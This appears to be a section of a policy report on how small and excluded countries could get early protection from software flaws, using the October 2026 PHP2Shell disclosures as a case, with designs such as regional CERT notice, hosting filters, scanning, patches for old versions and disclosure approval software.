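The American government and some unnamed international partners knew about the PHP flaws before the release. Nobody has shown that any of them used the knowledge for spying. But a government outside that group had to trust them without being able to check, and it had no chance to protect its own ministries in the meantime. Outside governments are in the same position when Chinese companies report unrepaired flaws to the state, or when American agencies keep a flaw secret.

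Losses from spying are the hardest to measure, because a successful spy leaves few traces and the victim may not know which program to examine. They are also the losses that a short list of informed governments does least to prevent. Telling fewer governments reduces the number of possible attackers, but each of them can then use the flaw against more countries that do not know about it.

An agency that knows of a flaw before the public patch has weeks in which it could break into vulnerable systems. The patch then protects only systems whose owners install it, and it doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier. A cloud company's filter may stop an attack before the patch is released, if the target uses that company and the company was told of the flaw.

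A country that searched with an open model would find some of the flaws that other governments know about, but probably not most, since different models often find different flaws. It would also have to search a great deal of foreign software, much of it without the source code, to find the one flaw that somebody was using against it.

Good security practice offers more protection here than an AI model does. In *Frontier AI*, New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, watch their networks for unusual behaviour, keep old systems and administrators' login pages off the internet, and plan how to respond and recover. A ministry that does this can catch an intruder who used a flaw it didn't know about, and can keep a break-in on one server from spreading to the rest. But it still can't fix the flaw until somebody tells it where the flaw is.

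## Ways to include smaller and excluded countries

A small country can get much of the benefit of early notice without receiving the notice itself. Its websites are safer if a hosting firm blocks attacks on them, if somebody tells the owners which servers need an update, or if a patch exists for the old software versions they run. Some designs tell more countries about a flaw early, and others protect countries that aren't told. The PHP flaws of October 2026 partly tested several of these designs.

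### Notice through regional bodies

National response teams already work together in regional groups. AfricaCERT connects African teams, APCERT connects teams in Asia and the Pacific, and a network created by EU law connects teams in the EU. A maintainer who knows nobody in Ghana or Fiji could notify one of these groups and leave it to tell the right people.

AfricaCERT and APCERT mostly offer training, joint exercises and information about attacks. AfricaCERT (2026) invited teams to virtual training during the Africa Internet Summit in June. The security company Resecurity supplies it with data on leaks and threats aimed at African countries. AfricaCERT's operations manager, Kodzo Gadzekpo Adomey, said in the company's announcement that the data helps it coordinate international responses. The service covers attacks and stolen data, and there is no public sign that AfricaCERT or APCERT is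 told about unrepaired flaws. The EU's teams are told about them, though manufacturers only have to report a flaw once attackers are using it.

Small teams could use the help. CERT Vanuatu's *Security Bulletin March 2026* (2026) passes on press reports of flaws that are already public, such as one that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had patched in its network switches. A team that relies on press reports can't warn anyone before a flaw is made public.

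If a regional body forwards the details to 30 members, more than 30 additional recipients could leak them. It would be safer for only two or three analysts at the regional body to have the details. During the embargo, they could search for exposed servers in every member country, then give each member's team a list of those in its country when the fix comes out. The teams would get no advance warning, but they would not have to do the search themselves, which might take a team of eight people days.

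This arrangement would also reduce a political problem. APCERT's members include CNCERT/CC, the Chinese team that receives companies' flaw reports under China's rules, so telling all of APCERT means telling China. Leaving CNCERT/CC out would force APCERT to take sides among its members. A small group of analysts could treat every member alike, provided the analysts' home governments can't demand what they know. That is hard to guarantee when a national team provides the staff, as Japan's JPCERT/CC does for APCERT's secretariat.

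The main cost is salaries. Somebody has to be on call at all hours, which probably takes five or six people per region.

### A day's warning without technical details

Maintainers could also warn every national team shortly before a release, giving the hour, the name of the software and some protective steps.

PHP's maintainers have twice given a public warning of this kind. After the leak of 20 October, they announced that a release was coming the next day. That evening, CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, published an advisory, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026). It told organisations to find their PHP applications, prepare to patch immediately, and consider taking applications off public networks if they couldn't patch at once. These instructions were useful even though CERT-EU had no technical details. But CERT-EU could say only that all versions since PHP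 5 might be affected, and it did not tell owners of old versions that they would get no official fix.

On 18 November, PHP's maintainers announced another set of security releases for the next day. Paločková (2026), in *Alert*, relayed the announcement for CESNET, which runs the Czech research network. The notice gave a half-hour window for the release and said that the critical flaws affected only unusual set-ups, so most owners could judge that they were probably not in the greatest danger.

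This second notice gave more detail than the foundation advises others to give. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (August 2026) says an advance announcement should give only the date and the fact that a security release is coming. The announcement should never mention the component, the symptom or the versions, because vague teasers "invite people to go looking".

Even naming the software in a warning may reveal too much, since Chainguard needed little more than that to find the October flaw. The warning should therefore go out only hours before a release, which leaves little reason to restrict it to governments. Making it public takes the maintainers almost no effort, and they don't have to decide which countries should receive it.

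Projects could publish security fixes on fixed days, as Microsoft does. The release date would then give attackers no hint about a flaw, and a response team in Wellington could plan its night shifts for the year. Emergency fixes would still come out on other days.

### Filters at hosting and network companies

A cloud or hosting company can block an attacker's requests to a server that hasn't been patched yet. The company needs to know what an attack looks like, but its customers don't have to learn or do anything.

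Two security firms, working without early notice, built filters to block attacks on the PHP flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company built its filter from leaked details. The filter was running more than three hours before PHP's fix came out and blocked its first suspicious request 24 minutes later. Over five days it blocked requests at 771 organisations in 73 countries. CloudLinux sent its customers a first filter at 09:08 UTC on release day and replaced it twice by 17:17 as new forms of the attack appeared, according to its response log, *Critical PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 / CVE-2026-109619* (2026). The company called the filter an interim measure because the underlying problem was broader than the attack it blocked.

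Filters can also reveal the flaws they block. A company like Cloudflare runs its filters on its own machines, where outsiders can't read them, but CrowdSec and CloudLinux send theirs to customers' servers, so an attacker could become a customer and study the rules. During an embargo, only filters that stay on the provider's own network are safe to use.

This design does little harm to a country whose websites already sit behind a large provider, but a local hosting firm in Malawi or Fiji is unlikely to get early notice. National response teams could give maintainers the names of the few firms that host most of their country's websites. Telling three such firms could protect more servers than telling the response team, because the firms can act during the embargo.

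Filters protect only systems whose traffic passes through them. A firewall usually sits at the edge of an organisation's network, in front of the systems that protect its websites, so traffic can reach it without passing through them. As of 26 October, CrowdSec knew of no confirmed break-in. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers with links to China had broken into 24 firewalls, after attacks on targets in four countries.

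### Scanning and private warnings

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the public internet every day and sends free reports to network owners and national teams in more than 170 countries. Each recipient learns only about exposed systems in its own network or country. Because the scans are routine, a search for old PHP versions doesn't reveal that a PHP flaw is about to be disclosed.

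The security company Censys did something similar in public after the October release. Its *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* shows how many PHP services remain on affected versions, by country and network, and is updated hourly. A response team can use it to see whether its country is patching more slowly than its neighbours. To phone the owners, the team still needs the individual addresses, which are better sent privately because an attacker could use them as a target list.

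Experiments show that warnings help somewhat. In 2014 Zakir Durumeric and colleagues warned the owners of servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. In about a week, 39.5 percent of the warned owners patched their servers, compared with 26.8 percent of a group not yet warned. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Frank Li and colleagues found that detailed messages sent directly to owners worked better than messages sent through national teams, but most owners still did nothing. Anyone who scans for flaws should therefore write to both the owner and the national team, so that the team can follow up with owners who ignore the message.

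Scanners that rely on a server's version number also raise false alarms. When a vendor adds a fix to PHP 7.4, the version number is still 7.4, so a scanner may report the patched program as vulnerable. Checking the installed packages can miss a vulnerable server. If an administrator installs a patch but doesn't restart PHP, the check shows the new version while the old one is still running.

Scanning the internet is cheap compared with repairing it, but it needs continued funding. In 2020 Cisco ended the sponsorship that had covered most of the Shadowserver Foundation's costs, and the foundation had to raise about $2 million to get through the year. Governments that rely on its reports could help fund it without accepting OpenAI's more drastic idea of automatically patching other people's servers.

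### Patches for versions the maintainers have dropped

PHP's maintainers support each version for four years, the last two with security fixes only. In October they patched version 8.2 and later. By 20:55 UTC, about seven hours after the official release, CloudLinux had published fixed packages for every version from 5.2 to 8.5. CloudLinux sells extended support, so it had staff and a reason to do the work.

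Free alternatives were less ready. On release day, AlmaLinux, a free Linux distribution, wrote in *php2shell (CVE-2026-109618, CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) that its team was still adapting the fixes and hoped to have test versions later that day. Moulin's *php7.4 security update* (2026) announced in May that the long-term support team of Debian, another free distribution, had fixed six flaws in PHP 7.4, an old version. Debian had scheduled that support to end on 31 August, seven weeks before the October release.

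Engineers had already written the patches, so a poor country's main difficulties are paying for them and installing them. A group of governments or a development bank could pay a company like CloudLinux to give its emergency patches to everyone. Without such funding, users who haven't paid can be left waiting for a fix that already exists. In 2017, Microsoft had already prepared a Windows XP fix for customers with paid support, but released it to everyone only after the WannaCry attack had begun to spread.

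The people who write these patches need details of the flaws in advance, so they have to be on the early-notice list. They could leak those details as easily as any other vendor. A government that installs the patches on its tax servers has to trust that they contain nothing harmful, and should insist on seeing the source code.

A good argument against making old software safer is that owners will keep it. Reclaim Hosting, a company that hosts websites for universities, used to offer old PHP versions to keep customers' sites working. Jadin (2026) explains in *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* that the company will now remove each version when official support ends. In October it upgraded most of its old sites to version 8.2 and used an adapted patch for some that couldn't be upgraded. A country could similarly offer emergency patches for a fixed period, say six months, to owners who agree to upgrade.

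### Shared access to AI models

None of these designs protects software that a country wrote for itself. To protect that software, the country needs a model that can search the code for flaws, and several countries could share one. A regional body could apply for Anthropic's Defense tier or run an open-weight model on its own computers, then check its members' tax and health software.

Each government would learn about the flaws in its own code, but the people running the model would learn about them too. The regional body should delete its findings once the government has them, for the same reason that Gold Eagle should. A member could also misuse the model to search a neighbour's software for flaws. The body could prevent most of this misuse by running the searches itself and giving members only the results.

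Britain's hackathons used £13,000 worth of tokens, so ten small countries with a similar amount of code each would need about £130,000 worth in total. Staff would cost more than the tokens. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, as saying that banks had used frontier models to find flaws "they are not equipped to fix". A ministry with two programmers would have even more trouble fixing the flaws it found.

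The closest trial of shared access supported by staff involves software projects rather than countries. The PHP Foundation (2026) used a grant from the Alpha-Omega project to create a security team for the many projects that other people build with PHP. The team's tasks include coordinating access to new security tools, sending good reports at a pace maintainers can handle, and finding help for projects that have no active maintainers (Barnes, *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*). A regional team for small governments could work the same way, with engineers who help write the fixes.

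It should leave open-source software to others, at least at first. The team behind OpenSSL told Poireault that the security reports and enquiries it receives had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. If ten more governments searched the same library, they would mostly add duplicates. Anthropic's OSS Scanner already searches large open-source projects for free, but nobody offers a similar service for Malawi's tax software.

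### Published criteria, appeals and FedTrust-CVDv2

A response team can't prepare an application if it doesn't know the criteria. The distros list for Linux distributions has published its entry requirements and its members for years, and applicants make their case on a public mailing list. A distribution needs users outside its own organisation, a record of at least a year of fixing security problems promptly, and somebody in the community to vouch for it. Vouching works well for people who already know one another, but a new response team in Vanuatu might have nobody to ask.

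A right of appeal would help teams that are refused a permanent place on the list for early notice. It can't help a team left out of a particular embargo, because that team doesn't know about the flaw. The people who hear appeals should not compete with the applicants and should answer within a few weeks. They could also offer trial membership, giving a new team a day's notice of less serious flaws and more notice as it shows that it can keep a secret.

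The coordinator of an embargo could publish the list of recipients some months after the fix. Outsiders could then check whether the coordinator had followed its criteria for choosing them, and researchers could measure whether early notice had helped. Spies could use the list to decide whose computers to search for details of the next undisclosed flaw, but most of the names would be easy to guess anyway, and the coordinator could list a small team that fears attack only by region.

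Somebody also has to make sure the details go only to the organisations on the list. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes software called FedTrust-CVDv2 for this. Before anyone sends a report, a named person approves one exact combination of evidence, message and recipients, and the approval has an expiry date. The software checks that the approval is still valid and that nothing has changed. If somebody adds a recipient or edits the message, the approval lapses and a person has to decide again. An AI model can suggest recipients but cannot approve them.

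Two of its rules would suit small countries. To add a recipient, the maintainer or coordinator needs a verified contact and evidence that the recipient uses or depends on the software, so being exposed to a flaw counts as a reason to be told about it. The second rule lets a person on call approve an emergency notice when there is a credible and urgent warning. The notice contains only what people need to defend themselves, much like CERT-EU's advisory.

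Syed and Khan tested the system on 675 made-up requests, 25 copies each of one valid type and 26 invalid types. It accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. Each invalid type contained a different kind of mistake, all of which the designers had thought of. When Syed and Khan switched off the check on recipients, the system accepted 25 invalid requests, which shows that the check works in the program. The test provides no evidence of how the system would perform in a real emergency, when people are tired and information is missing.

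PHP's maintainers did not use the system, and Syed and Khan don't claim that it would have prevented the early attacks. It also can't stop a recipient from leaking what it legitimately received. Calif could still have published its video, and Chainguard its patch. The system's record of who approved each recipient would be more useful afterwards, when an excluded team appeals or somebody checks the published list. Running the system would take staff time that volunteer projects don't have, so a coordinator such as CERT/CC would be better placed to run it.

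### Hostile and sanctioned states

Maintainers are unlikely to tell a government about a flaw early if that government may use it for an attack. Once the fix is public, helping every country carries much less risk, because attackers everywhere can already read the fix. A hospital in Iran needs the update as much as one in Italy, and criminals who take over a server in either country can use it against others. So patches, translated instructions and warnings about exposed servers can go to everyone at release.

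Governments have already agreed in principle to share information about fixes for software flaws. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, recommended 11 voluntary norms to the United Nations. Under one of them, states should encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information about available remedies. The General Assembly called on all states that year to be guided by the group's report. The norm supports sending a fix to a rival state on the day it is released, but it gives no state a claim to hear about a flaw that nobody can fix yet.

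Advisories could also go through a directory that the UN has run since 2024. Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one for serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 states have done so. The directory is for governments, so PHP's maintainers couldn't use it, but Germany or Japan could have sent the October advisory to every technical contact within minutes of its release. This would have cost almost nothing, and it would have tested whether the contacts answer.

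A neutral intermediary could do this more regularly, but neutrality is hard to keep. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, is registered in the United States. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. The International Telecommunication Union includes nearly every state and would be harder for one government to control. But its members are the governments that might want to use the flaws, so it should pass on only information that is already public.

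The law allows companies to share more about software flaws with other countries than they may assume. Since 2017, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates the export controls of 42 states, has exempted technology exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to incidents. This exemption does not lift sanctions on a particular ministry or company, and anyone offering direct help to a sanctioned body would need legal advice first.

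### A country with 2,000 PHP servers

Suppose a small country has 2,000 PHP servers. Hosting firms manage 800, and the servers' owners run the other 1,200. About 15 percent of the servers in each group run unsupported versions, the share VirusTotal found worldwide, so 300 servers get no official fix.

Suppose also that the hosting firms patch all their supported servers within a day, as Reclaim did for its shared and managed hosting. Owners who run their own servers patch at the rates in the Heartbleed experiment, which were 26.8 percent in a week without a warning and 39.5 percent with one. With no help at all, 953 servers would be safe after a week: 680 at hosting firms and 273 elsewhere. The designs would change this as follows:

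| Design | What changes in the first week |
|---|---|
| Notice through a regional body | The team has a list of exposed servers at release; about 130 more owners patch if its calls work as well as the Heartbleed warnings |
| A day's warning without details | The same 130 or so, but only if the team can find and reach the owners overnight |
| Filters at hosting firms | All 800 hosted servers have some protection before release, including 120 old ones |
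| Scanning and private warnings | About 130 more owners patch, and the team learns where most of the 300 old servers are |
| Patches for old versions | 168 of the 300 old servers become safe |
| Shared model access | Nothing for PHP; the team can search the country's own programs |
| Criteria and appeals | Nothing this time; the team may qualify for the next embargo |

The first two designs and the scanner's warnings mostly reach the same owners, so their gains can't simply be added together. The warnings do, however, work well with patches for old versions. With both, 1,274 servers would be safe after a week, and 726 would still be exposed.

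The danger to those 726 would depend on the attackers. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the October release, but most of it was probing. Half the addresses that CrowdSec recorded sent only one request in five days, and no public attack worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. In October this country would probably have had more than a week to catch up, unless somebody was targeting it in particular, but it can't count on having that long next time.

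A maintainer might hesitate to tell this country's team early because the 130 extra servers are only about 0.0025 percent of the 5.1 million PHP addresses that VirusTotal counted. If the risk of a leak is one in 10,000 per day, the rule for adding recipients justifies only about six hours' notice for that gain. If the team is as careful as the organisations CERT/CC has told, the rule justifies about a week. A small country's case for early notice therefore depends largely on its team's record of keeping secrets, and a warning the day before release is easier to justify than full details a week ahead.

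The country could do more for itself by moving servers to hosting firms. If it moved half of the 1,200 owner-run servers before the next flaw, 1,327 of its servers would be safe after a week, even with no warnings and no patches for old versions. The move can be quick if the host is prepared. Reclaim moved about 34 schools to a newer platform in bulk as part of its response to the PHP flaws, though some sites needed checking afterwards. The government would then depend on a few companies, perhaps foreign ones, and would have to make sure at least one of them hears about the next flaw in time.
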